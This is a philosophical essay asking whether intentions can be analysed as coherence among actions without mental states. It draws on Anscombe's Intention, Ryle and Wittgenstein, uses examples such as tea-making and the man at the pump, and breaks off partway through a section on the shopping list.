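# Whether intentions can be analysed as coherence among actions, without mental states

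## What it would mean to explain intention by coherence alone

Most philosophers of action today take an intention to be a state of mind that is about a course of action and helps to bring it about. A minority doubt that there is any such state. They start from a familiar way of explaining what people do. If someone is asked why she is breaking eggs, she may reply that she is making an omelette. Her reply names a larger action that the egg-breaking is part of, and it seems to mention nothing in her mind.

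Perhaps all explanation by intention works like this. On this view, the coherence account, having an intention would be nothing more than one's actions fitting together as parts of a wider action (here, making the omelette) or as means to it. On the rival mental-state account, an action is intentional because a state of the agent, such as a belief, a desire or an intention, explains it.

A woman fills a kettle at the tap, sets it on its base and switches it on. She may be making tea, filling a hot-water bottle or descaling the kettle. Her first movements are the same in each case, but an onlooker can usually tell which it was within a few minutes, when she reaches for a teapot, a rubber bottle or a sachet of citric acid.

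### Three uses of one word

Suppose a woman is making tea. She switches the kettle on intentionally, but she does not intentionally fog the window above it. She also switches it on with the intention of making tea. Here "intention" refers to her further purpose in acting, the "intention with which" she does it. She may also intend to take a cup up to her mother at five. This is a prospective intention, an intention to do something later, and people can apparently have one before they have taken any step towards carrying it out.

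Anscombe (1957) began *Intention* by separating these uses, and warned that anyone who studies only one of them is likely to say things about intention that are false of the others. She thought it implausible that the word is just ambiguous. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts it with "bank", which has separate senses, so we don't need a theory of what riverbanks and savings banks have in common. But making tea intentionally, filling the kettle with the intention of making tea and having intended all morning to make tea are obviously related, and a theory of intention should explain how.

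Theories differ in which use of "intention" they start from. According to Levy's *Disjunctivism about Intending* (2021), the orthodox view starts from prospective intention, a plan-like state directed at the future, and holds that the same sort of state guides the action when the time comes. Levy's own theory starts from intentional action instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also describes philosophers who start from the intention with which someone acts and treat "she is doing this in order to do that" as basic. A coherence account has to start from action already under way, because such action has parts and wholes to point to. It will therefore have difficulty with intentions for the future, such as the one about the cup of tea at five.

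### What the mental-state account adds

The simpler form of the mental-state account uses only beliefs and desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. This explanation mentions his desire but leaves unstated his belief that he can get a haircut at Gus's. In the version Donald Davidson made standard, the belief and desire together explain why going seemed worthwhile to Larry, and they also cause him to go. The woman wants tea and believes that boiling some water is a step towards it, and she switches the kettle on intentionally because this belief and desire cause her to do so. (They must cause it in the right way, which has proved very hard to specify.) On this account, her intention is not a separate mental state. To say that she acted "with the intention of making tea" is to redescribe what she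 did in light of what she wanted and believed.

Many philosophers think that this leaves something out, because a person can want something and know how to get it, yet have no intention of getting it. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, but stay at home until he also intends to go. So the other form of the account treats intention as a state distinct from belief and desire. Michael Bratman, who has developed this view in most detail, takes intentions to be elements of plans. An intention settles a question, which the agent then tends not to reopen without cause, and leads the agent to think about means. If the woman wanted both tea and coffee and has settled on tea, she stops comparing the two and starts wondering whether there is any milk.

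How much this conflicts with the coherence account depends on what "mental state" means, and participants in the debate do not always use the term in the same way.

Some people take a mental state to be a conscious episode, such as the thought "now for some tea" or a felt moment of resolve. Anscombe thought it useless to explain intention by introspection, and she argued that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature it has at the time. People can intentionally put the kettle on while thinking about something else. But a defender of the mental-state account can agree with this and deny only that mental states have to be conscious episodes.

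A mental state can also be a disposition, a standing readiness to act in certain ways. If the milk had run out, the woman would borrow some, and if the electricity failed, she would light the gas. To ascribe this readiness to her is to say what she would do, and it need not involve any view about what goes on inside her. A coherence theorist can probably accept such dispositions, since borrowing milk would be one more part of making tea. But the account would then cover actions she never performs, as well as how her actual actions fit together, and one may reasonably ask what about her now makes it true that she would perform them.

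A coherence account conflicts directly with the idea that an intention is an internal state with a causal role. *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions* (Lumer 2011) reports that many philosophers conceive of intentions this way, as states that represent an action and tend to cause it. *The Myth of a State of Intending* (Russell 2021), which contains one of the plainest statements of a coherence account, denies that an inner state of intention causally guides outward behaviour. Russell's theory still includes some of the agent's psychology. It relies on know-how, such as knowing how to bake bread by kneading dough, and he grants that know-how is a state. One could object that he has merely relabelled the intention. Russell replies that a person can know how to play basketball without intending to play, so the know-how cannot be the intention. That seems right, but it also means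 that the coherence account is narrower than it may first sound. It denies that intending is a state of mind, but it can allow that people who intend things have many other states of mind.

### Which coherence?

"Coherence" needs the same treatment, because two quite different relations go by the name.

Filling the kettle is a means to boiling water, and boiling water is part of making tea. The woman is filling the kettle because she is making tea, not the other way round. The coherence account is about this one-way relation.

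The other relation is mere consistency. While the kettle heats, the woman listens to the radio and waters a plant, and none of these actions interferes with the others. Consistency holds in both directions and does not explain any of the actions. The radio, for example, is not why the kettle is on. Any two actions that a person has completed are consistent, since both of them happened, so consistency can rule something out only among actions people have yet to do. Russell's example is Bill, who intends to meet Carla on the west side of town and Dan on the east side, while believing that meeting Dan will prevent him from meeting Carla. Bratman explains what is wrong in cases like this by rational requirements on intentions: they should be consistent with one another and with one's beliefs, and someone who intends an end should intend what he believes to be the necessary means. (The last requirement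 is usually, and confusingly, called "means-end coherence".) These are standards for intentions that a person already has. Bill fails to meet them and still has both of his intentions, so having an intention can hardly consist in meeting them.

Even the part-or-means relation is hard to define. Switching on the kettle helps to fog the window and adds a little to the electricity bill. If a means were anything that contributes to a result, the woman would count as intending both. If a means is instead whatever one does *in order to* bring something about, the definition already includes purpose, and a critic will say that this is intention under another name. The coherence theorist needs a relation tighter than causal contribution that does not presuppose an intention. Russell proposes the exercise of know-how. On his account, kneading is part of baking bread when the baker, in kneading, exercises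 her knowledge of how to bake bread by kneading dough. Russell says that he would like to explain what makes a movement an exercise of that knowledge when an outwardly identical movement might not be, but that he has no explanation to offer. He insists, though, that the explanation will not mention the agent's intention.

This is a real gap, and the best-known argument for the mental-state account relies on it. Suppose the woman would like both a cup of tea and a hot-water bottle, but boils the water only for the tea. Both reasons fit the action equally well, and Davidson's challenge is to say what makes only one of them the reason she acted.

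### From evidence to constitution

People who link intentions to the way actions fit together may be making any of several claims, and support for a weak one is easily mistaken for support for a strong one.

The weakest claim is about evidence: we find out what people intend from how their actions cohere. We see the kettle, then the pot and the caddy, and conclude that she means to make tea. Anscombe stressed that a plain description of what someone is doing very often gives his intentions as well. If we can see that a man is reading, we can usually say that he intends to be reading. But it does not follow that his intention consists of what we see. Speaks compares intentions to electrons, which physicists detect by the blips they cause on a measuring device, but which do not depend on the blips for their existence. He does not think this refutes Anscombe, because he reads her as making the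 better point that nobody can understand intentions for the future without first understanding intentional action. A defender of the mental-state account can accept the whole claim about evidence and treat the tea-making actions as effects by which we detect the intention.

A stronger claim is that "she is making tea" completely explains why the woman is filling the kettle, so that nothing about her beliefs or wants has to be added. Michael Thompson, the philosopher most responsible for reviving this idea, calls such explanations naive, and calls those that cite wants and intentions sophisticated. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, grants that it is very natural to hear the naive explanation as a dispensable way of giving a sophisticated one. One reason to hear it that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that if she is filling the kettle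 because she is making tea, then arguably it follows that she is filling it because she intends to make tea. But this entailment doesn't settle which explanation is more basic, and Thompson holds that the naive one is. Someone could also accept the claim about the kettle and still believe in intentions as inner states, for example to account for the cup at five, when there is not yet any wider action to cite.

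The strongest claim is that having an intention *consists in* one's actions standing in the part-or-means relation. Only this claim is the full reduction, and "coherence account" refers to it from here on. Russell commits himself to it, writing that an action becomes intentional "by being the whole that explains the part". On this account, baking bread is intentional because it explains the kneading, whereas on the usual view it is intentional because some state of the baker's mind explains it. Likewise, making tea is intentional because it is why the woman is filling the kettle, and nothing else gives the tea-making its purpose.

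The constitution claim is stronger than a claim of perfect correlation, because two things may always occur together even though neither consists in the other. Speaks extracts from Thompson the thesis that a person is doing something intentionally exactly when she is doing something else because she is doing the first thing. But Speaks notes that Thompson stops just short of offering this as an account of what intentional action *is*.

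### The kettle, with complications

Change the example a little and the constitution claim comes under strain.

In one variation, the woman does not want a hot drink. When the water boils, she holds a sealed letter addressed to her lodger in the steam until the flap lifts. She thought of this herself, having never done it or heard of anyone doing it. An onlooker familiar with kettles would have expected her to make tea. Cases like this give rise to the novelty objection, which holds that actions with no established pattern behind them can be explained only by the agent's states of mind, such as her belief that steam softens gum and her wish to know what the lodger is up to. The objection is strongest against anyone who thinks the wider action must be a familiar routine. The coherence account as defined above does not require that, because opening the letter is a wider action even if nobody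 has opened one this way before. But she still had to think of the method, which leaves the question of what role her thinking plays.

Novel actions can also be a problem for accounts that appeal to mental states. Levy considers a person who sees a ball fly past and grabs it. The grab is intentional, but it is odd to suppose that a plan guided it. Bratman had suggested that such a person may be following a general policy of protecting himself from flying objects. Levy replies that there must be a first time anyone catches a flying object, when no such policy exists. This counts against treating intentions as plans, but it seems not to affect the simpler belief-desire view.

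In another variation, the power fails just as she presses the switch. She makes no tea, but she filled the kettle in order to make some. The coherence theorist can reply that she *was* making tea until the power failed, much as a pedestrian hit by a car on stepping off the kerb was crossing the road. That reply is harder to believe if the socket has been dead since morning and she has no other way of boiling water, so she could never have made tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. If he is not walking home by the shortest route, he has an intention without the action it supposedly consists in. If he is, he is doing something he can no longer complete, and it is hard to say what directs his steps towards it apart from his intention. The failure objection, which generalises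 from such cases, is that intentions can exist even when the wider action fails, is impossible or never starts, so they cannot consist in that action.

The purest version involves no action. At three o'clock, the woman is in an armchair reading a novel, having decided to make tea at four. In *Intention as action under development*, Russell (2018) argues that an intention is an immature action, related to the mature one as a tadpole is to a frog. On that view, her tea-making already exists in the armchair, at a very early stage. In his later paper, Russell says that an intention is an action currently made up of some preparatory step. He counts mental steps, so it would be enough if she were working out whether there is any milk. But she may just read until four, then get up and fill the kettle. In that case, it is hard to find anything at three o'clock for her intention to consist in, except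 whatever it is about her that will make her get up.

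## Ryle and Wittgenstein: looking for intention in the circumstances, 1949 to 1953

At three o'clock, the woman in the armchair intends to make tea at four but is not yet doing anything about it. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to look for such an intention inside her. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that a hidden mental act lies behind every voluntary action. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, is a series of numbered remarks, many of them about what people mean when they speak of intending, hoping or expecting. Neither philosopher proposed a coherence account, but both books contain arguments useful for defending one.

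### Ryle against acts of will

Ryle argues against the theory of volitions, which holds that a man who voluntarily pulls a trigger first performs a mental act, an "act of will", that makes the muscles of his finger contract. He points out that nobody reports such acts. People don't say they performed five quick and easy volitions before lunch, and the theory's supporters cannot say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. If the theory were true, a judge could never know that a defendant had fired voluntarily, because the judge could not observe the volition behind the shot. Even a gunman who was sure he had willed the shot would not know that his willing it had moved his finger.

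Ryle's next argument is that volitions lead to a regress. Philosophers introduced volitions to explain what makes bodily movements voluntary, but a person can also do things voluntarily in his head, such as composing a limerick. Ryle therefore asks whether volitions are themselves voluntary. If a man could not help willing to pull the trigger, it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If his volition was voluntary, the theory implies that it came from an earlier volition, which came from an earlier one still, and so on without end. If someone answers that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary, Ryle replies that they are then presumably neither virtuous nor wicked either, which would be a problem for the moralists who rely on them.

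Ryle accepts that people choose and make resolutions. But most voluntary actions don't follow a period of indecision, and someone who resolves to get out of bed may stay there. People can also choose voluntarily, so if a prior choice were what made actions voluntary, they would have to choose to choose.

The regress argument is weaker against the modern mental-state account than it may appear. It assumes that a volition is something the agent *does*, so that we can ask whether it was voluntary, just as we asked about pulling the trigger. But wanting tea and believing that tea requires boiling water are not things the woman does. A defender can also deny that whatever makes an action voluntary must itself be voluntary, just as a mint makes coins genuine by striking them without having been struck itself.

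Ryle's more general complaint is that "What makes a movement voluntary?" is not a question about causes. To make this convincing, he needs an example of a non-causal explanation.

### The migrating bird

We can explain why a bird is flying south by saying that it is migrating. This also implies something about what the bird would do in other conditions, for instance that it would probably set off again if a storm forced it down. The statement can therefore be wrong in more ways than "it is flying south". But Ryle insists that only the flying need be going on at the time. Migrating is not a second process alongside it, so it cannot cause the flying.

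Ryle calls such statements "mongrel categorical" because they report an event and also say what would happen under other conditions. Similarly, someone who says that a sugar lump is dissolving says more than that it is wet, but doesn't mention a further, underlying event.

"She is filling the kettle because she is making tea" looks like an explanation of the same kind. It places what she is doing in a larger pattern and does not require a second event, hidden or otherwise, to cause the first. This is the most useful idea the coherence account can take from Ryle.

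One objection is that the bird is not acting on purpose. If "it is migrating" explains the flying without ascribing any intention, then fitting behaviour into a larger pattern is not enough to explain it by an intention. Ryle raises this objection himself by comparing the bird with a soldier who fixes his bayonet. The soldier may be obeying an order or getting ready to fight, and his movements may be the same in both cases. If he is obeying, he would have done something else if the sergeant had given a different order. He must also have learned what to do with a bayonet and how to take orders, whereas we can call a bird migratory without implying that it has learned anything.

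Ryle offers learning as only "a minimal part" of the answer. Someone can acquire the habit of falling asleep on his right side, but this is not a quality of mind. For Ryle, learning means becoming able to do something suitable in a range of situations, including ones the teacher never covered. On this account, the woman who steams open her lodger's letter need never have learned to open letters over a kettle, provided that she had learned enough about steam and envelopes to cope with a new task.

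But Ryle now appeals to what people *would* do. This gives him the start of an answer to Davidson's challenge. If the woman boiled the water only for tea, she presumably would not have boiled it if the tea caddy had been empty, however much she would have liked a hot-water bottle. Like any appeal to dispositions, though, this goes beyond how her actual actions fit together.

### Surroundings and practices

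In §621, his most famous remark about action, Wittgenstein starts with someone raising his arm, subtracts the arm's going up, and asks what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common but contested reading, on which he is asking what must be added to a movement to make it an action. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, that is not an action, and on this reading a theory of action should explain what was missing. Possible answers include volitions and intentions. Critics call such theories "additive" because they analyse an action as a mere movement plus something else.

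The remarks around §621 suggest that Wittgenstein distrusted the subtraction. He says in §613 that it makes no sense to speak of willing willing, which is close to Ryle's regress, and in §614 that he uses no instrument to bring about the movement when he raises his arm voluntarily. In §627, he imagines a man who decides to ring a bell at five o'clock. It would be wrong to say that this man notices his arm going up when the clock strikes. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention*, takes the point to be that people are not observers of their own voluntary actions. She also quotes a remark from Wittgenstein's other writings that describes voluntary movements as movements with their normal surroundings of intention, learning, trying and acting. The difference between raising an arm and its merely rising would then lie in the movement's surroundings rather than in something behind it.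 But his list of surroundings includes intention, so the remark cannot define intention in other terms.

In §§583–584, Wittgenstein gives two examples of how an event's surroundings help determine what it is. He imagines sitting in his room, hoping that someone will come and bring him money. If one minute of this could be cut out of its context, what happened in it would not be hope. In the second example, a minute of a coronation shows a man in robes having a gold crown placed on his head. In a society where gold is the cheapest metal and people think its gleam vulgar, the crown might be a parody of a respectable hat.

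Intention seems to work similarly. In §591, someone in a discussion opens his mouth, draws a breath, and then lets it out. Anyone watching can tell that he wanted to object and thought better of it, though in another situation the same breath would not show this. So it may be a mistake to look at three o'clock itself for what makes it true that the woman intends to make tea. If she thought "tea at four", that thought was a decision only because of much else about her life, such as that she knows what tea is and generally does what she has decided to do. Still, a coronation requires somebody to put a crown on somebody's head. Similarly, the fact that an episode counts as a decision only in certain surroundings does not show that there was no episode.

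In §337, the remark most often relevant to the coherence account, Wittgenstein writes that an intention "is embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions". He says he could not intend to play chess, for example, if the technique of the game did not exist.

Someone in a world without chess might push carved pieces around a chequered board and picture the next few moves. Her picture would fit any number of games with different rules, and nothing in it would make the game chess. McGinn explains this using Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. The list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect the words "Let's play chess" with all the rules of chess. A player does not have to run through the rules in her head, because she has mastered a technique that exists independently of her.

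The practice of chess is a condition of having the intention to play, but this does not make the intention identical with behaviour. Two club members may know the game equally well although only one of them means to play tonight. That member may find the club shut and never touch a piece, while the other moves the pieces to dust the board. Even the right movements are not always enough. In §268 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks why his right hand cannot give his left hand money. His right hand can hand over the coins and write a deed of gift, and his left hand can write a receipt, but the practical consequences of a gift would be missing.

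A defender of the mental-state account can accept all of this. A banknote is money only because there are banks and laws, but it is still a piece of paper in someone's wallet. In the same way, an intention to play chess could be a state of the player that counts as *that* intention because of the practice around her. Section 337 rules out only the idea that something in her mind could alone settle what she intends.

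Even if intentions depend on customs, people can still intend something new. Wittgenstein introduces chess while discussing how a speaker can intend the construction of a whole sentence before finishing it, and he says that being able to speak the language makes this possible. Since people constantly say things nobody has said before, the custom he has in mind need not be a fixed routine like the scripts that psychologists later proposed. Some intentions need no customs at all. In §647 he gives a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention, then notes a connection with sensations. A cry is the natural expression of pain but is not the pain itself, so even the cat's case gives no reason to identify the intention with the stalking.

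### Interrupted intentions

Suppose the doorbell rings just as the woman reaches for the kettle switch, and she never boils the water. If someone later asks what she was doing in the kitchen, she can say immediately that she was going to make tea. But she had not yet taken out the teapot, and the water could equally have been for a hot-water bottle. If her intention consisted in how her actions fitted together, she had done too little to settle what it was.

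Wittgenstein discusses cases like this in §§633–637, where someone breaks off mid-sentence and can say afterwards how it was going to end. Wittgenstein denies that the speaker must have silently thought the ending already. He compares finishing the sentence to continuing a line of thought from brief notes, except that the speaker does not interpret the notes. Other continuations were possible, but the speaker does not choose among them; he remembers that he was going to say this. He may also remember details, such as having opened his mouth, but not even all of them together show his intention. It is as if he could see only a hand, part of a face and a hat in a snapshot, and still knew for certain what the whole picture represented.

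This counts against a pure coherence account. Its defenders can say that the speaker was in the middle of a wider action, such as telling a story, and that the missing words were to be part of it. That may explain why he was going to say something, but not why he was going to say these words when others would have continued the story equally well.

Wittgenstein's remarks contain a reply, which relies on the surroundings and on what the agent says later. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal when the speaker makes it without consulting evidence about himself. In §638, Wittgenstein considers a man who says that for a moment he was going to deceive somebody. The evidence for this looks extraordinarily scanty, but Wittgenstein suggests this is because we are ignoring its history. He adds in §659 that we report past intentions to tell someone something about ourselves that goes beyond what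 happened at the time, not because the intentions were also going on then. According to McGinn, the whole background gives such a report its significance, and whether others accept it depends on their willingness to take the speaker at his word and on how well his story fits the surrounding evidence. For example, we would be slower to believe the woman about the tea if she had had an empty hot-water bottle under her arm.

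It is hard to say what makes the avowal true. If it reports an intention that she already had, we still don't know what having that intention consisted in. If it helps to settle what she intended, it does so only afterwards, and she may never make it. If the caller had brought such terrible news that she forgot about the kitchen altogether, most people would still think that she had been going to make tea.

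Perhaps her intention depends on what she would have said if someone had asked her on the spot. Wittgenstein hints at this in §660, where he compares "I was then going to say" with "I could then have gone on". The second sentence ascribes an ability, and one can have an ability without any particular process going on. This is probably the best form of the reply, but it relies on a fact about the woman at the time that is not a fact about how her actions fitted together, so a pure coherence account needs supplementing.

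The missing fact need not be an experience. In §646, Wittgenstein asks what right he would have to call a remembered sensation his intention, given that a particular tickle might accompany every intention he has. Like Anscombe's objection to introspection, this counts only against the view that intentions are conscious episodes.

### Whether they were behaviourists

Ryle did not set out to define mental terms by behavioural ones, though readers who see him and Wittgenstein reject hidden acts and special experiences may suspect that they have left only behaviour. He thought that most expressions shift their meaning too much from one context to another for philosophy to consist of definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* calls the conventional story about him "a fundamental misapprehension". In that story, Ryle finished off Descartes's division of a person into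 mind and body and proposed to replace it with philosophical behaviourism, the view that statements about people's minds are really statements about how they behave and would behave. Functionalism then replaced behaviourism, keeping Ryle's insight that mental states are importantly related to behaviour but treating those states as real.

Ryle's account of strength of will as a tendency to stick to tasks shows why he was called a behaviourist. But he also treats silent mental arithmetic and matching colours in the mind's eye as things that people really do, and sometimes do carelessly. He adds a qualification that a strict behaviourist would not have needed when he discusses a driver taking care. Being prepared for emergencies cannot be all there is to it, he says, because the driver is taking care *now*.

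In §307, Wittgenstein has an imaginary critic ask whether he is "a behaviourist in disguise", and answers that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a grammatical fiction. He agrees that no difference could be greater than that between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. He also sees no reason to deny that there are mental processes. The trouble begins, he thinks, when we talk of mental processes and states, leave their nature undecided, and assume that we may learn more about them one day. Many causal theorists treat intention this way, but that isn't obviously a mistake, since biologists talked about genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of.

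Behaviourism also fits badly with how people know what they are doing. An onlooker learns that the woman is making tea by watching her, but she does not have to watch herself. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §357 about talking to oneself. People do not observe their own behaviour in order to report that they are doing it, although he thinks the report makes sense only because they do behave in certain ways. Anscombe, his pupil and translator, later developed this asymmetry into her account of practical knowledge. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, asks whether Anscombe was a behaviourist and answers "Surely not". He quotes her concession that a man can form an intention and do nothing to carry it out, yet the intention can be complete "although it remains a purely interior thing".

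## Anscombe's Intention: the order of actions revealed by asking "Why?"

Anscombe allowed for intentions that nobody acts on, but she wrote in §4 of *Intention* that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider. Wiseman notes in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that 46 of the book's 52 sections are about what distinguishes intentional actions from others. Anscombe's main tool is the question "Why?", put to someone in the middle of doing something.

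### Asking "Why?"

People ask "Why?" for different purposes, as three examples from Speaks show. If I say that the cafeteria is serving french fries and you ask why, I may answer that the sign said so, which is evidence. If I say that the lights went out and you ask why, I may answer that a fuse blew, which is a cause. If I say that a man suddenly left a lecture and you ask why, I may answer that he needed more coffee, which was his reason for leaving. Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the same sense as we do about the man at the lecture.

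Anscombe could not just say that "Why?", in this sense, asks for a reason for acting, because "acting for a reason" is too close to "acting intentionally" to explain it. So she approaches the sense indirectly, through the answers that reject the question.

One such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that". If we ask the woman in the kitchen why she is fogging the window, she may say that she hadn't noticed. Another is that she knew, but only by observation. Speaks imagines a patient in physical therapy who watches in a mirror while a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is going round, but it would be silly to ask what she is doing it for. Anscombe contrasts observation with the way people ordinarily know the position of their limbs. A man can usually say that his knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle in it. She calls this knowledge without observation,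 and holds that people know their own intentional actions without observation too.

Some movements that we know about without observation are still involuntary, such as the jerk of the body as one drops off to sleep. Anscombe can't exclude them by calling them involuntary, because that notion raises the same problem as "intentional". She says instead that the sleeper knows without observation that he jerked, but cannot know in the same way what caused it. This test doesn't exclude cases like "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", where the speaker knows the cause without observation, but being startled was not his reason. Anscombe calls this kind of cause a mental cause.

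Anscombe separates reasons from mental causes by what the answer to "Why?" mentions. The answer gives a reason if it mentions something in the future that the agent is aiming at, or if it interprets the action, as "out of friendship" does. It also gives a reason if it mentions a past event that matters because of some good or harm in it, as when a man says he killed someone because that person had killed his brother. She admits that the boundary is not always sharp, for example in "I put it down because he told me to".

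Someone who answers "For no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?" A man who doodles on an envelope does it intentionally even if he has no further aim.

Speaks argues that the definition fails anyway. Someone who falls over because he is dizzy may know without observation both that he is falling and why, but he does not fall intentionally. Someone who deceives himself about his reasons may not know why he is acting, but he still acts intentionally. These examples do seem to defeat the attempt to *define* intentional action by what the agent knows. But Anscombe also uses the question "Why?" to find out how the things a person is doing are related. A coherence theorist needs this second use, and the examples do much less damage to it.

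### One action under several descriptions

Whether someone rejects the question depends on how we describe what she is doing. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of a cook chopping vegetables for a salad on a board that still has soap on it. She can tell us why she is chopping vegetables, but she would be dismayed to learn that the same strokes of the knife are getting soap in the salad. Oedipus likewise struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally, with one blow. Anscombe therefore says that actions are intentional only *under a description*.

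A coherence account has to accommodate the fact that the knife strokes alone do not determine which wider action explains them. The same strokes lead equally well to a salad and to a soapy salad.

### The man at the pump

In §23, Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the supply of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime, and the poisoner has calculated that if these leaders die, better men will take power. The poisoner has told the man at the pump all this.

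Many descriptions of this man are true. He is casting a shadow on a rockery as his arm moves, and he is making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. If we ask why he is casting the shadow, he may say he didn't know he was. But if we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he answers that he is pumping. He is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply, and he is replenishing it because he is poisoning the household.

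Anscombe labels these four descriptions A to D. Asking "Why?" about one description leads to the next, from moving his arm to poisoning the household. Asking "How?" reverses the order. He is poisoning the household by replenishing its water, replenishing the water by pumping, and pumping by moving his arm.

In §26, Anscombe says that the man is performing one action with four descriptions, each of which depends on wider circumstances than the one before. Moving the handle is pumping because the pump works, and pumping is replenishing the supply because of where the pipe leads. We can speak of four intentions, one for each description, or of a single intention, to poison the household, which includes all the others.

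The man can explain his pumping by saying "I'm replenishing the water supply" or by saying that he is pumping "in order to replenish the water supply". The first reply names something he is already doing, while the second sounds more like a report of what he has in mind. Anscombe treats the two as interchangeable in a case like this. This is probably the most useful observation in the book for a coherence theorist, because it suggests that the purpose of the pumping just is the larger thing the man is doing. Michael Thompson later built his theory of action on this observation.

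The two replies are not interchangeable when the goal is remote or uncertain. Anscombe's example is someone who goes to London in order to make his uncle change his will. It would be odd for him to say, on the train, "I'm making my uncle change his will". She suggests that the less we can take success for granted, the more we have to rely on "in order to".

The man at the pump reaches the same point. He hopes that the deaths will lead to an ideal society, but we would not say that he is creating one by moving his arm. Anscombe calls this a break in the series. Millgram attributes the break to the limits of the man's understanding. The man has some idea of how pumping will poison these people and how their deaths will change the government, but no idea how a new government would produce utopia.

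These breaks are awkward for the coherence account. Changing the will is why the traveller is on the train, just as replenishing the supply is why the other man is pumping, but no one is changing the will. A coherence theorist could say that the wider action is *trying* to get the will changed. That may be right, but many philosophers would explain "trying" in terms of intention.

The link between one step and the next also matters. In §22, a man says he is going upstairs to get his camera, and someone points out that the camera is in the cellar. If he agrees, but insists that he is still going upstairs to get it, we no longer understand him. If he had believed the camera was upstairs, his answer would have been good, even though going upstairs would not have got him the camera. So an action can have a purpose to which it is not actually a means, provided the agent takes it to be one. Millgram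 says Anscombe seems to allow even for a villager who thinks that a sufficiently dignified official can cancel an eclipse.

This gives Anscombe an easy answer to the novelty objection. The man at the pump can intend to assassinate a cabinet by poisoning its water without an established routine for doing so, as long as he sees how each step leads to the next. But this answer relies on what he thinks each step will lead to, which appears to be a belief.

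### Nothing added to the movement

Anscombe argues in §19 that no extra feature makes an action intentional. If there were such a feature, *I*, it would have to turn the man's muscle contractions and arm movements into an intentional action. Since actions are intentional only under descriptions, *I* would have to make it the case that he is intentionally *pumping* rather than, say, intentionally exercising his arm. But whether he is pumping depends on the pump, the water and the pipe. A feature of the man alone, at that moment, could match the right description only by chance, so it cannot be what makes his pumping intentional.

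Speaks thinks the argument works against some features and not others. Nothing about the state of a man's muscles or nerves, considered on its own, guarantees that he is pumping water. But suppose a movement is an act of waving if an intention to greet someone causes it in the right way. That intention is a feature of the agent and already specifies what he is doing, so its connection with waving is not obviously an accident.

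Millgram also finds the argument unconvincing on its own. Philosophers who think intentions are mental states do not think of them as labels that can be stuck on any movement. If intentions were such labels, chopping vegetables could be part of someone's commute or a way of enlisting in the army. But a state that guides someone's chopping has to fit what her hands are doing and what is on the board. Millgram says that Michael Bratman has read Anscombe carefully and, unsurprisingly, still thinks intentions are mental states.

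Millgram thinks the argument looks better when read with the pump example. On his reading, an intention is the *form* of an action, the way its elements make up a whole. An intention cannot be separate from the action, just as a statue's shape cannot be in a different place from the statue. Mental states may enable people to give their actions this form. But Millgram asks why, once we have seen the form, a philosopher, as opposed to a cognitive scientist, should care about the machinery that produces it.

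One reason to care is that the same movements, with the same results, can belong to actions with different purposes.

### The man who only wants his pay

Imagine another man at the same pump. He also knows that the water is poisonous, but he says that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. His arm moves in the same way as the first man's, and the same people die. If he is telling the truth, he is replenishing the supply intentionally but is not poisoning anyone intentionally, and Anscombe accepts this result. (Whether he is to blame for the deaths is another matter.)

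A coherence theorist will look for the difference between the two men in what else they do. The would-be assassin may check that the whole cabinet is at home, while the other man may check his payslip. Such evidence limits what they can plausibly claim. If someone had hired the second man specifically to deliver the poison, he could hardly say that the poisoning was no part of his purpose, since it would be how he earned the money.

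But the would-be assassin might be a regular employee who does only his usual pumping and collects his usual wages, so that the two men do exactly the same things. They differ in what they *would* do. If the water turned out to be clean, only the would-be assassin would be disappointed, and he might look for another method. As with Ryle's soldier, the difference is in their dispositions, not in how their actual actions fit together. Davidson's challenge arises here too, because a man may want both the wages and the deaths but pump for the sake of only one of them.

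Anscombe rejects the idea that the difference is an inner act, by which one man aims at the deaths and the other only at his pay. She calls it "obvious bosh" to think that people can settle what they intend by making a little speech to themselves. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, connects this with Anscombe's scorn for a corrupt version of the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that people may sometimes cause harm that they foresee but do not intend. Anscombe thought that if "directing" one's intention were enough, one could make any action lawful.

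In §§27–30, Anscombe considers what the inner act could be. It cannot be a conscious episode, such as saying "I hereby intend to be honest", because someone might say this to himself as a joke. It might be a non-physical act of will, but then she asks where it can be found. It might be whatever sets the body moving, such as a muscle contraction, but a cyclist knows that he is riding a bicycle and may know next to nothing about his muscles.

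Speaks adds that someone might enter a brain state that counts as an intention because of how it relates to his other brain states and to the world. Anscombe does not discuss this possibility there. Many philosophers now hold such a view, and her objections to explaining intention by little speeches do not affect it.

Anscombe can still say that the two men would give different true answers to "Why?", and that beyond a certain point only the man himself can settle the matter. But this doesn't explain what makes his answer true.

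### The shopping list

Anscombe's attack on inner acts also leaves her with a puzzle about knowledge. She thinks that a man painting a wall yellow can know without observation what he is doing to the wall. But he can also see the wall turning yellow, and these two ways of knowing seem to imply that "there must be two different things known": his intention, which he knows from the inside, and what is happening to the wall, which he finds out by observation. Anscombe thinks this conclusion is mistaken.

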